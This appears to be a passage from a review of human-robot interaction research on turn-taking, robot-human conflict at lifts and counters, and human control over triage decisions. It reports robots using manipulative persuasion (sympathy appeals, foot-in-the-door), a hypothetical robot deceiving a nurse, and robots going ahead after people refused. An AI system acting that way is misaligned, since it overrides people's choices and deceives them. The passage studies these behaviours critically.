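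It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the predictors, because the silence-based version also lacked early replies and the ability to handle interruptions. A rough estimate from the published delays suggests that early preparation alone might explain most of the gain in speed. Producing a reply took about 1.5 seconds. If the silence-based robot had started preparing one 0.2 seconds into each pause, it could have spoken after about 1.7 seconds, close to the combined version's median, and still waited for a full second of silence. Skantze and Irfan argue that preparing replies early without a predictor would also have led to more interruptions. It might have led to some, because people sometimes finished a last remark before the slow reply began, and a faster reply could have cut them off.

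The interruption figures come from the participants, who marked interruptions while listening to the recordings and could include moments when they had stopped talking because of the red light. Some of the 16.6% may therefore be due to the light. The researchers had also told participants that they could talk to the combined version as they would to a person, so they knew what to expect.

Even so, the predictors probably account for part of the difference. The combined version often replied after 0.6 seconds and still interrupted less, which a shorter silence threshold alone would not achieve. A fairer test would let both versions reply early and let people interrupt both, so that only the predictors differed. It would also need a noisier setting, because everyone in this experiment wore a headset microphone.

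### One robot and two people

A robot that talks with two people also has to recognise when they are talking to each other. Żarkowski (2019), in *Multi-party Turn-Taking in Repeated Human–Robot Interactions*, tested this with EMYS, a robot head that hosted a quiz for 16 pairs of people. Each pair discussed a question and then gave the robot an agreed answer.

The basic version of EMYS looked at the person its sensor registered as more active and responded after one second of silence. The other version followed human turn-taking norms more closely. It looked at the current speaker, left the pair time to talk, and responded when the last speaker looked at it or after two seconds of silence. Two judges, who didn't know which version they were watching, counted correct exchanges and errors. In the pairs' first meetings with the robot, with eight pairs for each version, the basic version handled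 51.5% of exchanges correctly, compared with 80.5% for the other version.

| Average number per conversation | Basic | Turn-taking norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct exchanges | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| Person had to repeat something | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Robot misunderstood an answer | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Robot repeated a question unasked | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Robot spoke out of turn | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Long, awkward silence | 0.1 | 0.0 |

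The version that followed the norms spoke out of turn more often than the basic one, but it had fewer repetitions and misunderstandings, which accounted for almost all of its advantage. One likely reason is that it less often mistook the pair's discussion for their answer. It could also use several microphones, so some of the gain may come from better audio rather than from following the norms.

Each pair then played again with the other version. The basic version scored 42.5% with people who had already met the better one, and the better one scored 69.8% with people who had already met the basic one. Żarkowski reports that both scores were significantly lower than in the first meetings, and suggests that people needed time to get used to a change in how the robot communicated. However, the analysis appears to count each conversation twice, once for each member of the pair. With eight conversations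 in each group, drops of this size could easily be due to chance. The difference between the versions in the first meetings is far too large to be due to chance.

People who met the better version first rated the basic version's ability to communicate about two points higher on a seven-point scale than people who met the basic version first, although it performed no better for them. Żarkowski calls this "benefit of the doubt". If this effect also occurs on hospital wards, a hospital can't rely on staff ratings alone to tell whether a software update has made a robot worse.

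In *Multi-party open-ended conversation with a social robot*, Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2026) let 15 pairs of young adults who knew each other talk to Furhat about anything they liked, whereas a quiz limits what people are likely to say. In one session the two people held separate conversations with the robot, and in the other all three talked together. The software tried to identify each speaker by voice and face, and GPT-3.5 chose whom to address and what to say.

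| Measure | Separate conversations | Group conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot addressed the right person | 92.6% | 79.3% |
| Speaker correctly identified by voice | 26.8% | 18.4% |
| Speaker correctly identified by face | 94.7% | 80.0% |
| People who said the robot interrupted or spoke over someone | 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Voice recognition mostly failed to identify anybody. This was less harmful than naming the wrong person, because the software could then rely on face recognition. When voice and face recognition disagreed, the robot sometimes looked at one person while answering the other. It also made mistakes when people talked over it. In one conversation, the robot asked a cyclist whether he rode alone, while his partner spoke over the question to ask whether he had tried mountain biking. The robot switched to the new topic but ignored the partner and asked the cyclist which trails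 he usually rode.

Replies took 1.35 seconds on average and sometimes nearly 5, not counting the time to transcribe people's speech. In a group, the conversation may have moved on by then. Yet 29 of the 30 participants said the robot followed the flow of their conversation. Abbo and colleagues tested only one version of the system, so the study can't show whether better speaker recognition or faster replies would help more. A newer model than the GPT-3.5 they used might choose the addressee better, but it would not fix the voice recognition.

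### How people adapt to a robot's timing

Error rates don't measure the work people do to keep a conversation going, so researchers study it by transcribing video in detail, including pauses, glances and movements. *Managing Turn-Taking in Human-Robot Interactions* (Majlesi, Cumbal and colleagues, 2023) transcribes 15 sessions in which Furhat greeted two people before a language game. The robot followed a script, asking each person, "What's your name?" and, after a pause of 0.3 seconds, "And where do you come from?"

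In all 15 sessions, the second person started to answer after the robot's first question, and the robot talked over them with its second question. Thirteen people broke off and started again once the robot had finished. The other two kept talking until they had finished their answer, then replied to the second question. People smiled, laughed or made a face, and one began again with the Swedish equivalent of "as I said".

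These participants had all just watched the robot ask their partner the same two questions. They recognised a round of introductions and answered as they would have answered a human host, without waiting for the second question as someone only learning the robot's habits would have done. One man began to say where he came from before the robot asked. A robot that repeats a routine therefore needs to be ready for earlier answers the second time.

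People adjust more when a robot gives them fewer cues. In *Situations of Group-Robot Interaction*, Jarske, Raudaskoski and colleagues (2025) filmed eight robotics students with Pepper, a humanoid robot that was idling and responded to only some of what they said. When Pepper didn't reply to "hi how are you", another student tried "hello", which worked. Students moved into the robot's line of sight, waved at the height of its face and leaned forward to speak. One student who had found a question Pepper could answer told a newcomer to ask the same question. Jarske and colleagues call this way of talking "robot speak", and the students learned it from one another as well as from the robot.

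The students also treated Pepper's head movements as turn-taking signals, although nobody had designed them as invitations to speak. When its head turned from one student to another, the second student took this as a cue to talk. Another student leaned in to look for a camera in its face. Its head turned towards her as she straightened up, and she stepped back and said, "oh god sorry". On a ward, a nurse might stop and wait for a robot to speak when it is only turning its head to scan the corridor.

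These analyses show how people repair an exchange, but the samples are too small to show how often people do so elsewhere. They also suggest that success rates can be misleading, since a conversation may go well because people have learned to avoid the robot's weaknesses. Żarkowski noticed that some quiz players tried jokes on EMYS, got no reaction and afterwards joked only with each other. Counting errors would not reveal this, because the robot made no further mistakes with jokes once people stopped telling it any.

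### Turns in a shared workspace

People and robots also take turns using shared space and objects. People can talk at once for a moment without harm, but arms reaching for the same object can collide, and a robot can't withdraw an arm as quickly as it can stop talking.

Chao and Thomaz, in *Timing in Multimodal Turn-Taking Interactions*, studied turn-taking with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A person and a humanoid robot called Simon took turns moving the discs in the same space. The researchers controlled Simon with a timed Petri net, a network that represents the conditions for starting each action and how long to wait.

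A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. Suppose the nurse and a robot both take sample tubes from one counter. A token in the place "counter free" means nobody is reaching. The robot's reach is a transition that requires this token and removes it, and the token returns when the arm is clear. A timed net can add a delay before a transition. In the puzzle, when the robot could not continue until the person moved, it waited one second before asking, which gave the person a chance to act without a reminder.

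Chao and Thomaz wanted to know whether the robot should be able to abandon an action halfway through. In an invented example, the robot's reach takes four seconds, and the nurse also reaches for the counter after two. If the robot always finishes, she waits two seconds. If it can withdraw in half a second, she waits only that long, but the robot has wasted 2.5 seconds and has to start its reach again. Giving way therefore doesn't always make a team faster, but it helps if her action is more urgent or if the task can't continue without it.

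The researchers tested robots with and without interruptible actions on 16 people, who each worked with only one version, and on 200 simulated users who varied in speed, initiative, compliance and correctness. Interruptible actions led people to take more initiative, which made the pair more efficient. They also balanced the work more evenly between person and robot and gave people a greater sense of fluency. With so few people in each group, individual differences in speed or confidence could affect the comparison. Simulation lets researchers test many users with known characteristics, but a simulated user's initiative follows from its settings, so only the experiment with people can show whether someone takes more initiative because the robot gives way.

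The timing of a turn also depends on when the other side has enough information to act. Chao, Lee and colleagues, in *Simon plays Simon says*, had 23 people play an imitation game with the same robot and proposed the principle of "minimum necessary information", which holds that the moment a person has enough information to respond matters more than the moment the robot finishes speaking or gesturing. The people whom Furhat interrupted fit this principle well, since they knew what kind of answer to give once they heard "What's your name?" Thomaz and Chao, in *Turn-taking Based on Information Flow for Fluent Human-Robot Interaction*, used the principle to make a robot give up its turn autonomously. A delivery robot that points at a tray while telling a nurse which one to take could lower its arm as soon as she reaches for the right one.

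A schedule could avoid some of these clashes by assigning each action in advance. Chao and Thomaz acknowledge that schedulers are excellent at producing efficient plans, but warn that people with less control over a plan may understand the robot less well and become less engaged. Taking turns also wastes time when the person's and the robot's actions don't get in each other's way, as when one places screws while the other drills.

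Designers can also change how readily a robot takes or gives up a turn. In *Controlling Social Dynamics with a Parametrized Model of Floor Regulation*, Chao and Thomaz describe a model with adjustable settings for how a robot seizes, yields and holds the floor, and how it keeps track of who has it. They tested the model with a person and a robot playing with toys on a tabletop. They argue that when and how often a robot seizes the floor should depend on its status relative to the person. A hospital might therefore make its delivery robots yield readily to nurses. But a robot that stops reaching whenever someone approaches a busy counter may never pick up its samples, so it also needs a rule for when to hold its turn.

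## Experiments on conflict between people and robots

When a robot keeps its turn at a busy counter or lift, someone else has to wait and may not agree to. Researchers studying these conflicts measure several reactions that are easy to confuse, including compliance (doing what the robot asks), acceptance (thinking its behaviour was all right) and trust (being willing to rely on it). A nurse who steps back because a heavy robot is rolling towards her has complied without accepting its behaviour. She may also like and trust a polite robot but still take the lift first.

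Much of the evidence comes from a series of experiments by the human-factors researcher Franziska Babel and her co-authors.

### Fifteen strategies at a station and at home

Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, took strategies from research on negotiation and persuasion and tested them in two online experiments. In one, 61 people imagined putting luggage into lockers at a railway station and blocking a cleaning robot's path. In the other, 93 people imagined preparing for a party in their own kitchen, 15 minutes before the guests were due, when a robot needed to vacuum the floor. Participants watched short videos of the robots, read how each one behaved, and then chose one of four responses: move at once, move, finish their own task first, or stay put.

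Each experiment had fifteen strategies. The table shows those for the station.

| Expected reaction | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Waited in silence; explained that it had to clean; pointed out that people would get a clean station |
| Negative | Repeated an order three times; gave a command ("Step aside!"); threatened to call security; approached in jerks; touched the luggage; grew louder so that bystanders noticed |
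| Positive | Asked politely; thanked the person; apologised; joked; asked for sympathy as a "poor cleaner"; promised thanks that bystanders would hear |

The researchers predicted that people would accept the negative strategies less but comply with them more. People did accept them less, but they did not comply more. At the station, 86% said they would move for a robot that promised public thanks, about as many as for one that apologized, but only 41% would move for one that drew bystanders' attention to them. At home, compliance was about 46% with the polite strategies and 26% with the negative ones. Some people showed reactance, resisting a request because it seemed to threaten their freedom. Between a tenth and a third said they would deliberately refuse a forceful robot, and in the kitchen nine people wrote that they would switch it off.

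Acceptance and compliance differed most clearly at the station, where people accepted no strategy more than silent waiting, yet nearly every other strategy was better at getting them to move. Compliance there did not correlate significantly with acceptance, but it rose with how much power people thought the robot had (a correlation of 0.61 for the negative strategies). At home, compliance rose moderately with acceptance and fell the more power people thought the robot had (−0.44). Babel and colleagues suggest that people feel in charge in their own kitchens, whereas in public they feel watched and less sure of their position. That is plausible, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Most of the people at the station were students, and those at home were 14 years older on average.

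People's reactions also depended on who used the strategy. People at the station accepted a threat more readily from a human cleaner than from any robot, but they were more tolerant of physical contact from a small Roomba vacuum cleaner. At home, people accepted jokes and appeals for sympathy only from a member of the household.

Only about 20 people judged each strategy at the station and 32 at home, so the ranking of individual strategies is uncertain. The paper is also inconsistent in places. In its detailed results for the kitchen, the command worked better than the plain statement used as a baseline, but in its summary the command worked worse. It also recommends humour for public places, although it lists humour as neither effective nor accepted there.

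### A virtual kitchen and repeated requests

The next experiment recorded whether people actually moved. In a virtual-reality kitchen, 57 people were sorting dishes under time pressure when a humanoid robot came in to clean where they were standing. The robot could ask politely, point out the benefit of a clean kitchen or give a command. Each person was assigned two of these requests in a fixed order, and the robot made the second only if the person hadn't moved within ten seconds of the first. A control group heard only that the robot would like to continue cleaning.

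Compliance was mostly between 40% and 60%. It did not differ significantly between the strategies, but with about eight people per group, the experiment could have missed even a large difference. In the first encounter, people rated robots that began with a polite request or a benefit higher for acceptance and trust than those that began with a command. This difference had disappeared by the second encounter, perhaps because the robot was no longer a novelty.

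A polite request followed by a command got 10 to 20 percentage points more compliance than the control, but people did not find it acceptable. One woman said she moved because the robot seemed determined and would otherwise have kept pestering her. A hospital that counted only how often people moved would consider this approach successful because it would not be measuring acceptability.

In a longer online experiment, 103 people went through six conflicts with a household robot over two sessions. The robot asked politely, gave a command or played down its request, and it either thanked people for complying or didn't. Playing down the request and then thanking people worked best, and it was the only combination for which people reported complying with the robot about as often as with a member of their household. People's trust in the robot grew over time. To keep that trust, a robot that says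 it needs only a minute has to finish in about that time.

### Priority at a lift

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, studied a conflict much like the one on the ward. In an online experiment, 335 people watched first-person videos in which they came to a small lift with heavy shopping and little time. A food delivery robot also arrived, and the lift had room for only one of them. Anyone who let the robot go first had to watch the lift leave and wait 30 seconds.

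The researchers varied three things. Before the encounter, people read that the robot was programmed either to be submissive and give way or to be dominant and not always give way. The robot then either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or demanded "Let me go first!", adding in both cases that the food would get cold. After people had chosen, the robot either waited or went in first, regardless of their choice. Everyone also had an earlier encounter in which the robot asked for nothing.

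| What people expected | Request | What the robot did | Would let it go first: no request | With request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives way | Polite | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| It gives way | Polite | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| It goes first | Polite | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| It gives way | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| It gives way | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |
| It goes first | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |

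People accepted and trusted the robot more when it asked politely and when it waited. Politeness probably also increased compliance. Averaged over the groups, 71% would give way to a polite request and 57% to a command, and a rough calculation on the combined groups suggests that chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Babel and colleagues conclude that politeness did not increase compliance, because none of the three comparisons between a polite request and a command was statistically significant, but in all three more people would give way to the polite request.

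The increase after a request is harder to interpret because the encounter without a request always came first. People who had already taken the lift once may have felt that it was the robot's turn.

The highest figure, 83%, came from people who expected a dominant robot but received a polite request. Babel and colleagues infer that expectations matter more than wording, and that the public may need to start seeing service robots as equals. But some of these people may have let the robot go first because they expected to lose anyway, having read that it was dominant and already seen it take the lift. Resignation probably doesn't fully explain the result, since this group also accepted and trusted the robot more when it asked than when it didn't.

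Some people chose to go first and then saw the robot go in anyway. Even when it had asked politely, these people reported more than twice as much reactance as those who had agreed to wait (5.6 against 2.4) and accepted the robot far less. In three of the groups, people said they would have given way more often to a human courier who behaved the same way, for example 86% of the time instead of 68%. However, they saw the robot on video and only imagined the courier.

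### Asking before entering someone's space

A robot may also need to come closer than a person would like. It can decide whether its task justifies that, or it can ask the person. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tested both options, with and without an explanation.

Twenty people each did a dot-to-dot puzzle while sitting inside a line of red tape about a metre from their chair. An experimenter operated the robot Pepper, which had to come within half a metre to "scan" the puzzle. In two of the four conditions, Pepper stopped at the line and asked whether it could cross. In the other two, it crossed without asking. In one condition of each pair, Pepper also explained that it needed information for its next task.

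People trusted the robot significantly more when it asked. The explanation made no significant difference, whether or not the robot had asked. The lack of an effect is more striking because Welzel and colleagues included a question about how helpful the explanation was in their trust score, which should have favoured the conditions that had one. Still, 20 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

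In interviews, people said that being asked gave them a sense of control and made the robot seem to respect their boundaries. One man was offended when the robot crossed, and he hesitated to show it his puzzle. Several people pointed out that when the robot crossed without asking, it gave its reason only afterwards, too late to reassure them. The experiment had no condition in which the robot explained first and then crossed without permission, as a robot with an urgent delivery might have to do.

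Welzel and colleagues use "partial automation" for a robot that asks before crossing the line and "full automation" for one that crosses without asking. But they had told everyone that no robot should cross the line, so the fully automated robot was also breaking a rule. A nurse who knows that a robot may enter a bay during its rounds might react differently. The result therefore supports keeping to agreed boundaries more than it supports asking permission at every step. It also suggests that correcting a person's model of the facts, as in model reconciliation, may not help if she understands what the robot did and objects to it.

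### Insisting once, then giving way

In the experiments so far, the robot followed a script. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa let the robot choose how long to keep to its own plan when a person disagreed. In their example, a person and a robot carry a table through a doorway. They can turn it either way, but one way gives the robot's sensors a better view of the door. If the person starts turning the table the other way, the robot has to choose between continuing its own way and following the person.

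The model assigns each person an adaptability, the probability that they will switch to the robot's plan after seeing the robot act on it. The robot isn't given this number, so it starts with a range of possible values and updates its estimate from what the person does.

Suppose a nurse and a robot are moving a bed through a doorway. The robot considers two possibilities equally likely: she is flexible and will switch with probability 0.8, or she is set on her way and will switch with probability 0.1. It turns the bed its own way, and she keeps turning it hers. A flexible person would do that 20% of the time and a determined one 90% of the time, so

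P(flexible | she did not switch) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%.

If she had switched, the probability would have risen to 89%.

Now let the robot's way be worth 10 and hers 6, with a penalty of 2 for each failed attempt to insist. At the start, the chance that she will switch is 45%, so insisting once is worth

0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × (6 − 2) = 6.7,

which is more than the 6 for giving way at once. After she has held out once, the chance that she will switch next time falls to about 23%. Insisting again is then worth only 5.4, so the robot should follow her. The real model plans over a longer sequence of moves, but it makes the same trade-off.

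In experiments with a simulated table-carrying task, teams did better with this robot than with one that only adapted to the person, and people trusted the two about equally. The same year, Nikolaidis and colleagues reported a similar result in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, where people controlled a robot that sometimes steered them towards a different goal. Performance was better than with a robot that strictly followed their preference, and people still trusted the robot that steered them.

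Nikolaidis and colleagues let the robot speak in later work on the same approach, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018). Telling people what to do was the most effective way to change their plan, and they kept trusting the robot. This seems to conflict with Babel's results on commands. One possible reason for the difference is that both partners wanted to get the table through the door, so a command helped them both, while a command at the lift helped only the robot make its delivery.

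The method assumes that the robot's plan is the better one. If the nurse resists because a drip line would catch on the door frame, the robot will interpret her resistance as determination, even though she is responding to a problem with its plan. In this example the robot gives way after one attempt, but that attempt could pull out the line.

### Detecting conflict through force

A robot that moves something with a person can detect a disagreement before anybody speaks. Suppose a nurse pulls a trolley to the left with a force of 20 newtons while the robot pulls it to the right with 12. The trolley moves left under a net force of only 8 newtons, because the other 12 newtons of her pull cancel the robot's. Force sensors at the two ends would show that the partners are pulling against each other, while a camera would show only a trolley moving slowly.

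Al-Saadi, Sirintuna and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Haptic Feature Set for the Classification of Interactive Motor Behaviors in Collaborative Object Transfer*, began with 12 pairs of people moving an object together. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on force and torque data. It recognised whether the partners were in harmony or conflict, and whether they were moving the object in a line or rotating it, with more than 91% accuracy.

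In *Resolving Conflicts During Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* (2023), Al-Saadi and colleagues replaced one of the people with a robot. While the forces indicated harmony, the robot helped move the object along a path it had planned. When the forces indicated a conflict, it stopped steering and followed the person. People used significantly less force with this robot than with one that always followed them or one that always kept to its own plan.

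The robot in this design never insists after detecting a conflict, which is a sensible default when both partners are holding something heavy. But opposing forces don't show what caused the conflict. The nurse may want to go another way, or she may have stumbled and be holding on to the trolley for support, in which case the robot should stop.

### Disputes about methods and motives

The psychologist Gerald Matthews and colleagues have proposed that people in conflict with a robot will dispute its methods if they see it as a tool, and its motives if they see it as a teammate. If a robot carrying blood takes the lift ahead of a patient, a nurse who sees it as a tool may ask whether its timer is accurate, while one who sees it as a teammate may ask why it put its delivery before her patient. A sensor reading might satisfy the first nurse, but the second would want to know whose blood it was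 and who decided that the robot should go first.

The support for this theory is indirect. In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (2022), Lin, Panganiban, Matthews and colleagues had 118 people rate their trust in a robot's judgements of whether simulated city scenes were dangerous. They told half the participants that the robot relied on physical evidence, such as sensor readings of weapons, to encourage them to see it as a tool. They told the others that it relied on psychological cues, such as facial expressions, to encourage them to see it as a teammate. People's general attitudes to robots predicted their trust better when the robot used psychological cues. This fits the idea that people judge a robot differently depending on whether they see it as a tool or a teammate, but the participants were rating the robot's decisions rather than arguing with it over a goal.

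The Chalmers interviews contain slight evidence of disputes over motives. One person said the robot seemed to be testing limits, and others heard a rude or "sassy" tone although only its wording had changed. But Pepper looks human, and the researchers did not compare people who saw it as a tool with people who saw it as a teammate. In the lift experiment, 57% of people described the robot as a machine or tool and 42% as an assistant or servant, so both views can be common for the same robot. To test the theory directly, researchers could describe one robot as either a tool or a teammate, stage the same conflict under each description and classify what people object to.

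### Robots that intervene between people

*Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (Jung, Martelaro and Hinds, 2015) studied conflict between people in the presence of a robot. The experiment had 57 teams, with 114 participants in total, work on a problem-solving task. In each team, an actor working for the researchers attacked someone either personally or over their work. In half of the teams, a robot responded by trying to repair the damage.

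Jung and colleagues expected the robot to ease the conflict, but its intervention after a personal attack made people more aware of the conflict. They suggest that this could be useful, because groups tend to suppress such incidents instead of dealing with them. That may be true for a team with time to talk afterwards, but during an emergency, drawing attention to an insult could do more harm than letting it pass.

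Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018) had a robot mediate between young children who quarrelled during play in *"Stop. I See a Conflict Happening."* The children were more likely to resolve their conflicts constructively when the robot stepped in. They quarrelled over things like toys, and a robot that pauses the game can give both children a moment to think. A dispute between a nurse and a surgeon also involves rank and professional responsibility, so the result may not apply on a hospital ward.

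### Persuasion and manipulation

Most of this work is open to the objection that it gives machines techniques people use to influence each other, which machines can repeat all day. The "poor cleaner" robot at the station asks for sympathy for a hardship that robots don't suffer. The promise of public thanks relies on people caring what bystanders think. For the home, Babel and colleagues recommend the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which the robot makes a small request before its main one. This works because people like to be consistent, but it gives them no better reason to agree to the main request.

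A robot can also influence people without manipulating them. If it truthfully tells the nurse that its samples will spoil in ten minutes, she can weigh that against her patient's needs. If it said the same when the samples would keep for an hour, it would gain her compliance by deceiving her. The researchers who ran the virtual kitchen experiment propose comparing robots with people. People comply with about 70% of polite requests from each other, so the researchers would consider a rate of 90% or more undesirable for a household robot outside an emergency. Such a high rate is a useful warning sign, but the rate alone doesn't show whether people were tricked or had a good reason to comply, as everyone would if a robot correctly reported a fire.

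A better test is whether people can say no. Babel and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps always be able to refuse without negative consequences such as shame, and that robots perhaps should not be assertive where another solution exists. Some of the polite robots at the lift did badly by that standard, because they asked "Would you please let me go first?" and went first even when the person said no.

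Under mutual adaptation, the robot insists for longer with people who give way easily, so over many encounters the most obliging nurse would get her own way least often. Each decision might look reasonable, and she might still trust the robot. To detect this, a hospital would have to record who gives way to its robots and how often, as well as how quickly deliveries arrive.

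## Scenario and simulation studies of ethically sensitive decisions

A rule about who goes first could settle most disputes at a hospital lift, but it is much harder to write a rule for two patients who both need the only bed with a heart monitor. Suppose the scheduling program has reliable figures for both. Patient A has a 50% chance of survival without the monitor and 80% with it, while patient B has a 70% chance without it and 90% with it. The monitor adds 30 percentage points to A's chances and 20 to B's, so a hospital that wants to save as many people as possible gives the bed to A, while one that gives scarce care to whoever is most likely to survive gives it to B.

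Even if the program gets all four figures right, there is still reason to leave the choice to a person, because the figures don't show which principle to follow. Calibration can't settle that either, because it needs examples with known right answers. Someone must also take responsibility for the choice, which a program has no legal standing to do.

A decision is ethically sensitive if it could do serious harm, if people have competing claims that cannot all be met, or if it affects someone's consent or privacy. These features often occur together. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a surgical robot that detects a complication. Treating it may save the patient but leave her with a quality of life she has already told her doctors she doesn't want. In the paper's other example, a surveillance drone invades someone's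 privacy if it profiles him and may endanger other people if it doesn't. Almost every decision on a ward affects somebody, so sensitivity is a matter of degree. Van der Waa and colleagues call a situation sensitive when its moral side is important enough to need more thought than an ordinary decision.

### Meaningful human control

The usual requirement for ethically sensitive decisions is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that it should apply wherever life, physical integrity, freedom or privacy is at stake. They set two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

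The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts they depend on, in changed circumstances as well as those it has already encountered. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A bed-scheduling program could make the same kind of mistake if it learned to rank patients by the ward they came from because one ward usually had the sickest patients.

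The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose an engineer knows that nobody has tested the scheduling program on children, but assumes the hospital will decide when to use it. The nurse in charge knows that she will have to answer for the result, but thinks the program works for everyone. Neither meets the condition, so the program is not under meaningful human control.

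On this account, having a person approve every decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) lists the usual difficulties for a nominal operator: too little information, too little time, and a display that favours one answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. A program that followed a manager's orders to put rich patients first could meet both conditions. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons should count. If the patient, her doctor and the hospital disagree, someone has to settle the disagreement before an engineer can build the system. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), the concept of meaningful human control remains vague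 and contested in law.

### Who notices and who decides

Van der Waa and colleagues (2020) describe four ways to divide moral decisions between people and machines. The arrangements differ in who has to notice that a case is sensitive and who decides it.

| Arrangement | Who notices | Who decides | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision-maker | A person who supervises all the work | The person | Too much to watch, or so little that attention drifts |
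| Supported | A person who watches only for sensitive cases | The person, after the machine explains the situation | The explanation may bias the person |
| Coactive | The machine, while the person does other work | The person and the machine together | The handover may take too long |
| Autonomous | The machine | The machine, using values that people gave it beforehand | The values may be incomplete or out of date |

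van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, then developed three designs that they could test on triage, the sorting of patients by the care they will get. Consider a retired teacher of 70 and a nurse of 45 who has children. Both have severe symptoms, and there is one intensive-care bed left.

If the machine only advises, it shows the physician each patient's chances with each kind of care, recommends who should get the bed, and gives its reasons. She still decides for every patient, so the machine may improve her decisions but doesn't reduce how many she has to make.

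If the machine allocates cases by ethical sensitivity, it assigns care to the straightforward patients itself. It passes two patients, a teacher and a nurse, to the physician because both need the same bed. The physician can take over any of the machine's patients or hand it some of her own.

Under supervised autonomy, the machine makes every decision according to values the physician gave it in advance. If she said health workers should come first, the nurse gets the bed at once. The physician can watch and ask for an explanation, but she can't intervene, only change the values before the next round.

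In the experiment, the machines in the second and third designs gave each patient a simple score. A patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones or 1 for mild ones. The physician could prioritize groups of patients by age, profession, gender or whether they had children. For each priority she set, patients in the group gained 0.25 points and all others lost 0.25. A score of 2.5 or more led to intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 to a ward bed, and anything lower to treatment at home.

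These small adjustments add up. Suppose the physician gives priority to people under 60, health workers and parents. The nurse scores 3.75. The teacher, who has no children, scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, so she would go to the ward even if intensive care were empty. A patient with average symptoms who belonged to all three groups would score 2.75 and get an intensive-care bed. The physician may have meant her priorities only to break ties between equally ill patients, but they can outweigh how ill a patient is.

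### Triage with seven professionals

Seven health professionals tested these designs in the Netherlands in November 2020. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. They sorted 16 invented patients alone and then 16 more with each design, always starting with advice, then allocation, then supervised autonomy. Patients arrived quickly and their health declined while they waited. One participant missed the allocation round because of technical problems. The participants thought aloud during the task, and van der Waa and colleagues interviewed them afterwards about control, responsibility and the machine's explanations.

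When a machine advised them, the professionals felt in control and responsible for the patients. But when the advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign to change their minds. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best." In fact, it came from ten people without medical expertise, who had the easier task of judging the patients as if there were no shortage of beds.

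Other work also suggests advice can influence moral decisions too much. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis that used a similar triage task, participants failed to compensate for a biased adviser. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, cites an experiment in which people who had worked with an industrial robot were more willing to break a moral rule for the greater good.

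When the machine allocated cases, work went faster, and everyone valued being able to overrule it. Yet five of the professionals found it hard to keep track of the patients, because the machine's decisions affected their own decisions. If it filled the intensive-care beds, they had fewer options for their own patients. Some left cases with the machine without reading its explanations because they had no time.

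All the participants disliked supervised autonomy. They did not feel responsible for the machine's decisions, even though it was following the values they had stated, and none felt that stating those values had given them control. One participant said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

Supervised autonomy was clearly the least popular design, although the paper gives three different figures for how many people preferred the advising machine (three, five and all seven). Participants always encountered supervised autonomy last, so tiredness may partly explain its unpopularity. It was the only design without a way to intervene, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people object to a machine that makes moral decisions or to one they can't stop. The only professional who favoured it did so on condition that a person could overrule it.

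### A larger test with laypeople

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 21 people from outside medicine and varied the order of the three designs. They measured three kinds of control: whether people felt in control, whether the team's decisions followed the triage guidelines, and whether the decisions matched each person's own values. A medical expert had judged beforehand which decisions would follow the guidelines.

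Only 54% of decisions followed the guidelines. The 16 patients had to share three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, so following the guidelines every time was often impossible. Teams did best when the person and the machine divided the patients, and next best when the machine gave advice. People working alone did worst, and autonomous machines did not do significantly better than they did.

In the study by van den Bosch and colleagues, people working alone had the final word on everything and got the lowest score. That makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that people follow the guidelines best when they have the final word. A better reading of the results is that people and machines each caught some of the other's mistakes. Practice may also have raised the later scores, since everyone did the task alone first.

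Some participants did better by deliberately breaking the guidelines. They sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward when the guidelines called for intensive care, which saved a bed for someone who might need it more. This let them follow the guidelines more often across the whole group. The machines couldn't adapt to this change of plan, which is a practical reason to let a person reassign the machines' cases.

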